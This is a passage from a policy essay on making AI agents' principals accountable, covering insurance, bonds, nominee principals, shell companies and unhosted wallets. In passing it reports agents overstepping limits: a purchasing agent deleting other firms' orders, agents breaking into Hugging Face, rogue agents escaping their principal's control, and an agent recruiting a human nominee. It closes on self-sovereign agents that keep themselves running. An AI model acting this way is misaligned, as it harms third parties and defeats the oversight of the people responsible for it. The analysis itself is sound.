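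In the other example, care costs 2.49 and cuts the chance of the same harm from 15% to 10%. A person with assets of 50 takes care, because it reduces their expected loss by 2.50. If the law makes that person buy insurance, the premium leaves them with less than 50 to lose, so care saves them less than it costs and they stop taking it.

A surety bond avoids some of this. Suppose a surety guarantees $2 million for the wholesaler. After an accident, the surety pays the factory and then reclaims what it can, so the wholesaler still loses its $400,000. The bond is like an insurance policy with a deductible equal to everything the wholesaler owns, except that the surety pays the factory the full amount, so the factory doesn't have to collect part of it from the wholesaler. The wholesaler will take the $3,000 precaution even if the surety cannot observe how careful it is. A cautious surety might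 demand collateral, though, which would bring back the main disadvantage of the deposit.

Pooled funds mainly help victims. Shavell mentions public funds that pay unsatisfied judgments after car accidents, such as the one New Jersey's motor insurers contribute to. A similar fund could pay the factory even if the wholesaler had broken the law and had no insurance. But careful firms would pay for careless ones, and a flat contribution would give no firm a reason to be more careful.

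*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents post cryptocurrency as collateral, and that those with a poor record post more. As with a deposit, the collateral can't exceed what the agent's backer owns. Its advantage is that a program can release the money without a lawsuit, even to someone who doesn't know the principal's name. Someone still has to establish that the agent did wrong, and although a program can detect a missed payment on a blockchain, it can't determine why a factory closed.

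In *Insured Agents*, Hu and Chen (2025) consider general tests of misbehaviour brittle because agents do such varied work. They also point out that many agent protocols treat agents as identities that are easy to create. An operator who loses one stake could start again under a new name, unless the stake is large or something ties the identities together.

Xu would first hold the agent's human sponsor liable, then move gradually towards insurance and stakes. Under his compulsory insurance scheme, the insurer pays the damages and then recovers them from whoever is liable, possibly including the sponsor. If the insurer could recover from the sponsor who bought the policy, the arrangement would work more like a surety bond than ordinary liability insurance.

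### What insurers would cover in 2026

The wholesaler may already have some cover without knowing it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers had not priced this risk and often did not know they were carrying it.

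Many insurers are now preparing to stop covering AI. The fullest account is Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. Most filings use templates from the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording. In July, its parent company confirmed that it was considering further exclusions for AI agents.

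One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the wholesaler could lose its cover because the factory's complaint mentioned the purchasing agent, even if the agent hadn't caused anything. But insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own.

Specialist insurers are starting to offer the missing cover. The British insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June. CSIS lists Armilla, which covers AI errors up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which covers up to $50 million. Both limits are far above the wholesaler's $2 million, so the market has enough capital to insure a firm like this one. Developers of the most advanced models have more trouble getting enough cover. OpenAI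 reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in late 2025, while facing claims in the billions.

For the wholesaler, the policy's wording matters more. AXA XL's AI extension to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use somebody else's, so a wholesaler whose agent runs on another company's model would probably not qualify. An insurer that did pay would recover little from the model's developer. OpenAI's standard business terms, for instance, limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

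CSIS quotes the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. The CSIS analysis recommends licensing AI verifiers, and it was paid for by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed that idea. The filings themselves are on record, however. If lawmakers made cover compulsory while standard insurers were withdrawing it, any firm that specialist insurers turned down would be barred from using agents.

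### Can an insurer tell who is careful?

The wholesaler's incentives depended on whether the insurer could see the review, and at present insurers see very little. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market cited by CSIS, insurers said they often did not know whether a customer used AI at all, and collected little data on it. Trout and colleagues compare two other surveys. Nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison suggests, but does not show, that underwriters are overconfident.

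Annual questionnaires are a poor fit for software that changes quickly. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that OpenClaw, the assistant in the gym case, changed its name twice within a week and had more than 260,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026. A wholesaler could have renewed its policy in December and then, in February, handed its purchasing to a program that no underwriter had heard of.

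The record of cyber insurance is also discouraging. According to the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, whose study CSIS summarises, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance further attacks. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort liability for agents, warns that insurance risks moral hazard unless liability depends on checking how the agent operates.

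On the other side, know-your-agent checks would make insurance work better by giving insurers something to observe. Shavell notes that insurers can cheaply check whether a customer has installed a safety device but struggle to check how the customer behaves. Some of the most useful precautions for an AI agent are more like devices because they leave evidence. They include a spending cap on the card, a signed mandate that names the permitted suppliers, and a log that the agent cannot alter. An insurer could, for example, confirm the cap with the card network.

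AIUC already requires its customers to meet a published standard for agents, with outside tests every quarter. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for AIUC, would set premiums partly by testing each system directly, much as a cyber insurer might hire someone to try to break in. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes linking an insurer's expected losses to records of an agent's actions, the setting it works in and the customers exposed to it.

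Some evidence from other industries suggests that this can work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Judgment-proof firms offer the clearest opportunity, because they have little reason to be careful before they are insured. Trout cites studies of environmental damage in which firms behaved as Shavell predicted, and a 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower in which mandatory cover improved outcomes in drilling.

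The wholesaler's $12,000 review falls between the two kinds of precaution. An insurer can confirm that the company pays a reviewer and that she opens the log every day, but it can't easily tell whether she reads the log or just clicks through it. An insurer would do better to give its largest discounts for limits that the software enforces, and smaller discounts for human supervision. If insurance became compulsory before insurers could verify even the software limits, everyone might end up paying the same premium and nobody taking care.

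### What made cars, tankers and reactors insurable

Massachusetts made motor liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Car crashes are easy to insure against because most are small and largely unrelated. Insurers have records of millions of them, and each driver's history gives some indication of how careful they are. The law requires only a modest minimum amount of cover, and a police officer can trace an uninsured car by its licence plate.

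Purchasing agents resemble cars in their numbers and in the size of most of their mistakes, but they have no comparable claims history. The comparison also raises the question of who should buy the insurance. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect self-driving cars to shift liability from drivers to manufacturers. Manufacturers can more easily bear it themselves, so the shift would weaken the case for requiring drivers to insure. Liability for agents could shift in the same way. The wholesaler decides how much its agent may spend and whether anyone watches it, so it should insure against mistakes in those decisions, but it has no control over flaws in the underlying model.

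Ports enforce the insurance requirement for oil tankers. According to CSIS, a tanker needs liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. When the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude in 2012, most of the world's tankers stopped carrying it and Iran's exports collapsed. Tanker spills can be enormous, but ships are large and easy to identify, inspectors can examine them, and shipowners share the biggest losses through mutual insurers they own. International treaties also limit what an owner owes and provide a fund for some of the damage above that limit.

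Banks and card networks could refuse to serve an agent without proof of cover, as terminals do with tankers. An agent could avoid this check by paying in stablecoins directly from its own wallet. The tanker case also shows how much power compulsory insurance gives to insurers, and to any government that can put pressure on them.

Nuclear power was especially hard to insure, because a reactor accident could cost more than insurers were willing to cover and there was almost no history to estimate the odds from. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divided the loss into layers. Today each American operator carries private insurance, all the operators contribute if an accident exceeds it, and the federal government provides a backstop if both run out. CSIS points out that the scheme covers only about a hundred reactors, all in known places and under a single regulator. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio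 has called for similar compulsory insurance for AI companies. Such a scheme would suit the few companies that develop the most advanced models much better than the millions of firms that might use an agent.

### When every copy fails together

Insurance depends on most policyholders not having an accident in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms like the wholesaler, each with a 2% chance of a $2 million loss, and collects $400 million in premiums. If the accidents are independent, it can expect about 200 claims a year and will almost never face more than 250. If instead all the agents run on one model and a single defect makes them fail together, the insurer has no claims in 49 years out of 50 and $20 billion of claims in the remaining year. The average is still $400 million a year, but in the year of the failure the insurer would probably go bankrupt and leave most of the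 victims unpaid.

Real losses would fall between these extremes, though Trout and colleagues say three companies' models account for over 80% of business deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom CSIS quotes, says insurers cannot afford one provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

A defect in a shared model won't necessarily cause losses at every firm that uses it, because firms give their agents different permissions, suppliers and budgets. Spending limits also limit what a common defect can cost. If the defect made 10,000 agents each waste $5,000 before their card networks stopped them, the total would be $50 million, which the insurer could pay from one year's premiums. But a spending cap would not have prevented the factory's closure, since the agent caused it without paying anyone.

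Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses that result from the failure of a model provider. This is prudent for a private insurer, but in a compulsory scheme it would leave victims with nothing after the kind of failure that harms the most people at once. A law that required cover would therefore also have to say which exclusions it allowed and who would pay for the excluded losses.

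Some losses would be too large for any private market. Trout and colleagues think insurers could, with difficulty, absorb an AI catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that governments would have to cover most of any larger loss. They sketch a version of the nuclear scheme, which CSIS supports, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

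The objection to a government guarantee is that it is a subsidy, and that developers who expect a rescue may take more risks. CSIS concedes that there is evidence of this from the federal terrorism insurance programme, so it wants the industry's own money to pay first. Weil and colleagues would instead expand punitive damages. If a smaller accident or near miss revealed the risk of an uninsurable disaster, courts could charge the developer for that risk while it still had money to pay. This depends on such a warning coming before the disaster, and on a court recognising it.

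### Harm that somebody intended

Liability insurance covers accidents. If the wholesaler's owner told the agent to take deposits for bearings that did not exist, no insurer would expect to pay, and a policy that covered such fraud would be a bad one. As Trout puts it, "Insurers will never replace the police." Compulsory insurance is weakest against the fraudulent principals whom the rule is most meant to identify. It would still be an obstacle for a nominee with no assets, who would have to persuade an insurer to cover them.

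Lawmakers could require insurers to pay the victim even then, and to recover the money from the dishonest principal. A surety bond suits this better, since the surety already has a right to be repaid. Either way, honest principals would bear part of the cost through higher charges, and insurers would have more reason to investigate customers before accepting them.

It is less clear what counts as deliberate when an agent chooses a harmful method that nobody asked for. The purchasing agent deleted the other orders on purpose, in the ordinary sense, but the wholesaler did not intend it. Since the law treats software as having no intentions of its own, an insurer should regard the deletion as an accident. The policy's wording may still exclude it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies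 define a "user". CSIS explains that if the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does, and that coverage is most doubtful once the principal has lost control of the agent. A compulsory policy would need to define "user" to include the agent.

### Who should have to buy cover?

No AI law or bill in CSIS's survey, which runs to August 2026, appears to require insurance or a bond for AI agents. Illinois and New York require developers of the most advanced models to have outside audits. Connecticut will offer legal advantages to companies that volunteer for verification. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier. China's March guidelines encourage insurers to offer more cover for AI. Werbach's voluntary top tier of registration would include a surety bond.

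Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, combined with strict liability for some harms. Trout would require insurance only for catastrophes and only from a few leading developers, through a specialist insurer that the developers might own jointly. He argues that a broad but shallow requirement would achieve less. A rule covering every agent with financial access would be broad, and it would probably be shallow for most small firms.

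Compulsory cover is also easier to justify for some victims than for others. Shavell argued in 2005 that such requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm harms its own customers, because customers who know the risk can take it into account before they buy. The wholesaler's suppliers can likewise protect themselves by asking for a deposit, but the factory could not. The best argument for making the wholesaler carry insurance or a bond is that it would protect strangers, especially in countries where the law also holds the principal liable without proof of fault.

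The required amount would have to reflect which systems an agent can reach as well as how much it can spend. A spending limit is easy to check, but the agent in this example had a limit of $5,000 per order and did $2 million of damage by deleting records. Motor insurance laws similarly don't base their minimum on the price of the car, because a cheap car can injure someone as badly as an expensive one.

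## Can the rule be enforced against nominee principals?

Anyone who wants to use an AI agent for fraud can simply name somebody else as its principal. A *nominee principal* is a person or company recorded as an agent's principal that neither controls the agent nor benefits from what it does. In an earlier example, the wholesaler's agent paid $30,000 from its stablecoin wallet to a selling agent it found online, and the bearings never came. Under the rule, the wholesaler could find out who the selling agent's principal was and sue. But if the registered principal is a student who was paid $1,000 to sign a form, suing would bring the wholesaler hardly any closer to recovering its money.

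### Whose name goes on the record

Nominees differ in what they know and what they could stop, so a penalty that deters one may be useless or unjust against another. The student is a *paid front*. He knows he is lending his name and may suspect why someone wants it, but he has no access to the agent. Banks deal with similar people, called money mules, who let other people's money pass through accounts in their names.

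A fraudster could also name a shell company as the agent's principal. Shell companies are legal persons that can hold bank accounts and other assets, but *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes them as having no substantive business purpose. The paper quotes a firm that sells companies telling customers that a corporation could serve as "a fall guy, a servant, a good friend or a decoy". A company has no knowledge of its own, so a court has to ask which human is behind it, and that person may be another paid front.

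A victim of identity theft has agreed to nothing, and probably first hears of the agent when a creditor demands payment.

An AI agent might even recruit its own nominee. RentAHuman, a website through which agents can hire people, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests tasks such as inspecting a storefront or collecting a package. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, calls the site's success symbolic for now. A photograph with the article shows someone in Budapest, hired through the site, holding a sign that reads "An AI hired me for this job". The number of profiles doesn't show how many jobs have been completed, and holding a sign involves far less responsibility than signing as an agent's principal. Still, lending a name requires no skill, and the recruit may not realise that the client is software or that signing makes him answerable for what the software does next. Whoever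 set the agent running is still its real principal, even if that person never told it to find a nominee.

Honest companies can create nominees too. Suppose the wholesaler registers its purchasing clerk as the human accountable for the purchasing agent. The operations director sets the card limits, an outside vendor updates the software, and the clerk can neither pause the agent nor cancel an order. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an automated system she barely controlled, which protects the system and the firm behind it. This is unjust to the clerk, although the suppliers are no worse off because they know the company and can sue it.

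An older case from New Zealand shows that the law can punish a nominee without reaching the people behind the nominee. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, recounts that a court convicted Lu Zhang of 74 counts of giving a false address but soon discharged her from custody because she clearly knew of no other crimes. The rest of what GT Group had done was legal under New Zealand law, although the group had also formed shell companies that money launderers used on behalf of Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel.

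### A company with no humans in it

A shell company can usually be traced in principle to some human, however many other companies stand in between, but the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that there need not be one. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he proposed that a limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of company whose owners are called members, could continue with no members at all. The founder would set up the LLC, adopt an operating agreement (the private contract that governs it) under which the company does whatever a piece of software decides, and then leave. The company could still own property, make contracts and sue, so the software could do these things through the company without being a legal person itself. No human inside the company would have the power to overrule the software.

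Matt Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, thinks courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and LLC statutes generally assume that members or managers run the company. Bayern (2019) replies in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that a definition does not override a statute's operative rules, and that New York's rules describe situations in which an LLC survives the loss of its last member. He argues that if the definition allows a company to have no members for a while, it gives courts no basis for deciding when that period must end. But a judge could reasonably answer that a provision for replacing a lost owner was never meant for a company designed to have none.

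More troublingly, Bayern claims that the outcome of this dispute hardly matters, because an operating agreement can leave human members in place but make them "powerless figureheads". American states also leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state where it was formed, so one permissive state would be enough to allow this arrangement. In a post for Oxford University's law faculty, Bayern (2019) concluded that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent autonomous entities.

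LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that the technique works but objects to its consequences. He thinks such companies would be useful mostly for crime, because software cannot be imprisoned and can copy itself. He also doubts that governments could find them. American states compete to sell company charters, so they have little reason to question their customers closely. If a state does not know who controls its companies, it cannot identify the ones that no one controls.

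A rule on financial access could avoid much of this problem. Bayern accepts that a memberless LLC would remain subject to outside regulation, and a law could forbid banks from serving a company that has no human in control, even if the state where it was formed allows such companies. A company with no members would satisfy a rule that required only "an identified human or firm", so lawmakers would have to require that the chain of principals end with a human.

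American banks already apply a similar rule. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements* (2026), they must identify each individual who owns at least 25% of a company and one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing it. A company with no members would have no owner to report but would still have to name a manager. If nobody really managed it, it would need a nominee, and the bank would still have to judge whether the person named on the form is in charge.

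### What happened when researchers asked for anonymous companies

International standards already require that shell companies be traceable to their real owners. In "Global Shell Games", a 2014 post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, the political scientist Jason Sharman explains that he, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson ran an experiment because they were frustrated by how poorly anyone measured the effect of such policies.

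In 2010 and 2011, researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and emailed almost 3,800 businesses that form companies for customers, in more than 170 jurisdictions. Each email gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company, such as limiting liability and preserving confidentiality, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the business would need. The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and other details, so that some customers looked harmless and others posed an obvious risk of corruption or terrorist financing. They rated a reply as compliant if the business demanded an authenticated copy of the real owner's photo identification, partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy, and non-compliant if it would form the company without any identification.

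The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compare the two rounds.

| Response to the email | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Authenticated identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary copy required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

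In the first round, 22% of the businesses that replied asked for no identification. A customer would have had to approach an average of 11 businesses to find one that asked for none, compared with 10 in the second round. Findley and colleagues give this small difference little weight, partly because the second round drew on a different pool of businesses. But there was no sign of improvement, even though governments had tightened their rules in the decade between the rounds.

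Rich countries did worse than the offshore centres they often criticise. A customer would have had to approach more than 25 offshore businesses to find one that asked for no identification, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most American businesses ignored the emails, but more than 40% of those that replied offered a company without asking for identification. Allred, Findley and colleagues also report in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in OECD countries were significantly less compliant than those in developing countries.

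In *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) randomly varied what customers said in their requests to businesses. Businesses complied less often when the customer offered to pay a premium, while mentioning international law had no significant effect. The first finding matters for nominees because people who need to stay hidden would probably pay extra.

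Banks were not much better at recognising risk. In a later experiment, reported in *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies, some with suspicious profiles and some without, and asked internationally connected banks around the world to open accounts for them. The banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike. They were also insensitive to how much money was on offer, which is hard to explain if they were weighing profit against risk. The researchers suggest that banks may simply follow routines. Such a bank would check an agent's credential exactly as instructed, but would not question why a student was the principal of an industrial bearings business.

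The shell-company figures count offers made by email, not completed sales, and some businesses that never replied may have been avoiding a customer they distrusted. More importantly, the experiment tested whether a customer could stay anonymous, and identifying a customer is easier than finding out who is in control. The strictest business in the study would have asked for an authenticated copy of a passport, and the student has a passport. The experiment therefore probably overstates how effective the rules are against nominees.

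### Ownership registers in Britain and the United States

Britain keeps a public register of companies and the "people with significant control" over them. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) defines these as people who own or control a company, for instance by holding more than 25% of the shares or by influencing key decisions without formal ownership. That definition covers a fraudster who directs a company through a front. But for years nobody verified the entries, and Findley, Gullo and colleagues found a Mr XXXXXX and a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", on the register.

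Since 18 November 2025, Companies House, which runs the UK company register, has required directors and people with significant control to verify their identities. *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reports that after a year about 90% of live companies had complied and people had made over 75,000 corrections to their personal data. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) puts compliance at 88.1% on 11 November, with another 11.4% of companies on a route towards compliance or enforcement.

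Identity verification should make it much harder to put a false or stolen name on the register, which is Companies House's stated aim. It does little to stop people from being paid to act as fronts, since they can verify their identities truthfully. If a student is paid to front a company, the register can now show that he exists and agreed to be listed, which helps anyone who wants to question him, but it can't show whether he runs the company.

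The first prosecutions also suggest how small the penalties can be. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that a London court fined three directors £80, £166 and £307 in September 2026. With costs and surcharges, the most any of them had to pay was £515. Nobody accused them of being nominees. Two had acted as directors without verifying their identities, and the third had verified his own but let a colleague carry on without doing so. The third conviction is a useful precedent for AI agents because it held someone inside the company responsible for a breach he knew about and could have tried to stop.

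The United States has moved the other way. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required tens of millions of companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that the requirement took effect in January 2024, that lawsuits repeatedly interrupted it, and that an interim rule exempted domestic companies in March 2025. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they need not report their American owners. FinCEN will delete the information Americans have already filed.

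Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would remove a burden from millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security, according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026). The burden was real, and the great majority of owners are law-abiding. But a supplier cheated by an agent registered to an American shell company can no longer hope that investigators will find the owner in a federal database. Congress could reverse the exemption. In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that Congress had the power to pass the Act, though the challengers have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

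From 2018, American banks had to identify and verify a company's owners each time it opened an account. Under an order that FinCEN issued on 13 February 2026, they must do so only when the company opens its first account, when they learn of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. If those procedures call for another check, Cleary Gottlieb notes, the bank may rely on its old records if the customer confirms, even orally, that they are still accurate. Banks may still check every time a company opens an account.

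The SBA Office of Advocacy reports that FinCEN thinks the order is unlikely to weaken the system, and for most customers that seems right. If the wholesaler opens five accounts in a month, its owners are the same each time. The risk is greater when a company changes hands after opening its first account and the new owner opens another for an AI agent. The bank might then have a verified record of the wrong person. A know-your-agent law that relied on that record would also identify the wrong person, so lawmakers should add connecting an agent to an account to the events that require a fresh check.

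### Why someone would do it for $1,000

Suppose the student is offered $1,000 to be the agent's principal. He has a 5% chance of being caught, and a court could then take the $10,000 he owns. His expected loss is 5% of $10,000, or $500, so he accepts if he cares only about money. In general, a nominee accepts when the fee is greater than the chance of being caught multiplied by what he would lose.

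The student would refuse to be a nominee if the chance of being caught rose above 10%. He would also refuse if he stood to lose more than $20,000, but he doesn't have $20,000, so a larger fine would not change his decision. This judgment-proof problem is worse for nominees than for firms because a fraudster can choose people who own very little. Courts could imprison such people, but they usually reserve prison for those who knew what they were taking part in, and nominees often don't know much.

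The fraudster can also offer the student more money. If better enforcement raised the chance of being caught to 20%, the student's expected loss would be $2,000, and he might ask for $2,500. A fraudster who expects to steal $30,000 would pay that, but one who expects to steal $2,000 would not. Enforcement against nominees therefore works something like a tax on fraud, eliminating small schemes first and raising the costs of the large ones that remain.

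Lending a name repeatedly is even more attractive. Suppose the student signs up for ten agents, each with a separate 5% chance of exposing him. He collects $10,000 in fees and spends them as they arrive. The chance that at least one agent exposes him is about 40%, but he can lose his own $10,000 only once, so his expected loss is about $4,000. His expected gain is therefore about $6,000, more than ten times that from a single agent.

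He may also underestimate his chance of being caught. If he thinks it is 1%, he will count the possible loss as only $100 for a single agent. Publicising convictions could therefore deter some nominees without any change in the law, provided the penalties are large enough. A British front who received £1,000 and had to pay £515, the largest total in the September cases, would make a profit even if he was certain to be caught. A court would presumably treat a deliberate front more severely than a director who filed paperwork late.

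None of this applies to the victim of identity theft, who never made a choice. It applies poorly to the purchasing clerk, who gets no fee for being the accountable human and may risk her job if she refuses. Raising the penalty makes her position worse but gives the wholesaler no reason to supervise its agent better.

### Which remedies reach which nominees

Five remedies come up most naturally, and each has a different blind spot.

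| Remedy | Nominees it helps with | Where it fails | Who else it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for whoever controls the agent, whatever name is on record | Powerless employees, and fronts or shells whose controller the victim can find | The controller stays hidden | Vendors and lenders with some influence over an agent |
| Strict liability for lending a name | Paid fronts with something to lose | The front owns nothing | Relatives and employees who signed in good faith |
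| A limit on agents per person | People who lend their names in bulk | Each front signs only once | Honest firms that run many agents |
| Duties on company-formation businesses | Shell companies and stolen identities | A front has genuine documents | Founders with unusual paperwork |
| Bonds | Fronts and shells with no money | The losses exceed the bond | Honest small firms |

A law could place liability on whoever sets an agent's limits, holds its keys or receives its profits, even if somebody else's name is on record. Arbel and colleagues describe the purpose of identification as connecting an AI's actions to the humans most able to control them, and a nominee is, almost by definition, not one of those humans. Under such a law, the wholesaler would remain liable, and the clerk would owe nothing for an order she could not have stopped.

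It is hard to prove who controls an agent when a fraudster has hired a nominee to hide that fact. Lawmakers could require courts to presume that the named principal controls the agent unless he shows that somebody else does. A paid nominee would then have a strong reason to say who paid him, and the fraudster would have reason to fear being named by any nominee he hired. But a nominee recruited by the agent itself may not know who controls it, since he has dealt only with software. The presumption would also be unfair to a victim of identity theft, who should only have to show that the signature was not hers.

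Control is a matter of degree, too. The company that trained the model, the vendor that updates the agent and a bank that lends against the wholesaler's stock can all influence what the agent does. If the law treated all influence as control, these firms would charge for the risk or withdraw. The British definition is a reasonable starting point because it is based on who can influence key decisions. For an agent, those would include how much it may spend and whether it keeps running.

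If lending a name carried strict liability, the student could not defend himself by saying he didn't know what the agent was for. Suppose his 5% risk comes from a 10% chance that someone traces the fraud to him and a 50% chance that a court then finds he knew enough to be liable. Strict liability removes the second condition, so his risk doubles to 10%. His expected loss rises to $1,000, which equals his fee, so on average he gains nothing.

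The same rule would also apply to a daughter who registers a shopping agent for her elderly father, or a clerk who signs because her manager told her to. Lawmakers could limit it to people who are paid to lend their names outside their ordinary employment. They should also make employers cover any liability that an employee incurs as the named human. The law should explicitly exclude victims of identity theft, since they didn't lend their names.

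**Limits on agents per person.** A simple cap would prevent the student from collecting ten fees, but it would also prevent the wholesaler from running ten purchasing agents, and a large retailer may run thousands. A better rule would limit how many unrelated businesses one human may answer for and let firms register as many of their own agents as they like. This depends on verified identities, since otherwise one person could register under several names. Fraudsters would respond by recruiting more people, but that is still some improvement, because every extra recruit costs money and could become a witness.

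Penalties for breaching duties are better aimed at formation businesses than at nominees, because the businesses have more to lose and deal with many customers. Suppose a firm worth $1 million earns $6,000 a year from customers whose stories it doubts. A 5% chance of losing its licence is an expected loss of $50,000, so it should turn those customers away. The student accepted despite the same 5% risk because he had so little to lose.

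The evidence gives this remedy some support. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found that formation businesses complied more often in jurisdictions whose laws were stricter in 2010, although the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. Many countries do not regulate these businesses at all, so anyone can form and sell companies. Those countries would have to license the businesses before they could threaten to revoke a licence.

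Businesses would have to do more than copy a passport, because a nominee's passport is real. They would have to ask what the named person does in the company and judge whether the answers make sense. Some businesses would find it easier to reject anyone unusual, including foreign founders and people without standard documents, so regulators would need to examine refusals as well as approvals.

If the selling agent had needed a $30,000 surety bond, the student would have been unlikely to get one without collateral. The fraudster might have supplied the collateral through him. In that case the bond would not have revealed the real principal, but the wholesaler would have recovered its $30,000 and the fraudster would have gained nothing from that sale.

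A bond works this way only if it covers everyone the agent cheats. If the agent took $30,000 from each of 20 buyers before anyone complained, a $30,000 bond would leave $570,000 of losses uncovered. A surety could reduce the gap by requiring the payment firm to hold new sellers' receipts until the goods arrived. Honest sellers would then wait longer for their money, which would be hardest on small firms with little cash.

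Liability based on control would mean the purchasing clerk didn't have to pay, but none of these remedies would give her any power over the agent. The law should therefore also specify what an accountable human must be able to do. At a minimum, she should be able to suspend the agent's permission to spend, and the company should be barred from disciplining her for reasonably doing so. A bank could test this by asking her, without warning, to pause the agent. If she had to ask the operations director for the password, the bank would know that the wholesaler had registered the wrong person.

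## Can an agent hold and spend money outside the checks?

A bank can turn away a doubtful nominee and a card network can decline an agent it doesn't recognise, but a rule that relies on these gatekeepers can't stop payments that bypass them. The wholesaler's agent also has $50,000 in stablecoin. If it holds the wallet's keys itself, it can pay a seller before any firm can ask who is accountable.

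### Money that needs only a key

A crypto wallet is essentially a private key and an address derived from it. Software can generate both without opening an account or giving a name, and anyone can then send money to the address. Self-custody means controlling the keys directly, with no intermediary that could check or refuse a payment. American regulators call self-custody wallets "unhosted".

Many people use self-custody for ordinary reasons, such as the fear that an exchange will collapse with their money in it. The wholesaler might choose it so that its agent can buy data for a few cents at a time. Mao and colleagues cite OpenClaw, the assistant from the gym case, as an example of software that lets an AI model control private keys directly or sign payments on someone's behalf. If the wholesaler keeps its own copy of the key, it can empty the wallet when the agent misbehaves. Otherwise,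 only the agent can move the money, even though it still belongs to the wholesaler.

In the United States, FinCEN (2026) withdrew a proposal on 5 October that would have made financial institutions keep records, verify identities and file reports for certain transactions involving unhosted wallets. It described the withdrawal as part of the administration's deregulatory agenda. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the agency also dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers, including transfers of cryptocurrency. Both plans would have produced better records of the points where such money enters and leaves the regulated system, but neither would have identified who was behind a payment from one private wallet to another.

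### What would make an agent financially independent

Having a wallet doesn't make the wholesaler's agent independent, because it stops running as soon as the company stops paying for its model and servers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that would not depend on a company in this way. This self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that acquires and spends the resources it needs to keep running, with no continuing human involvement.

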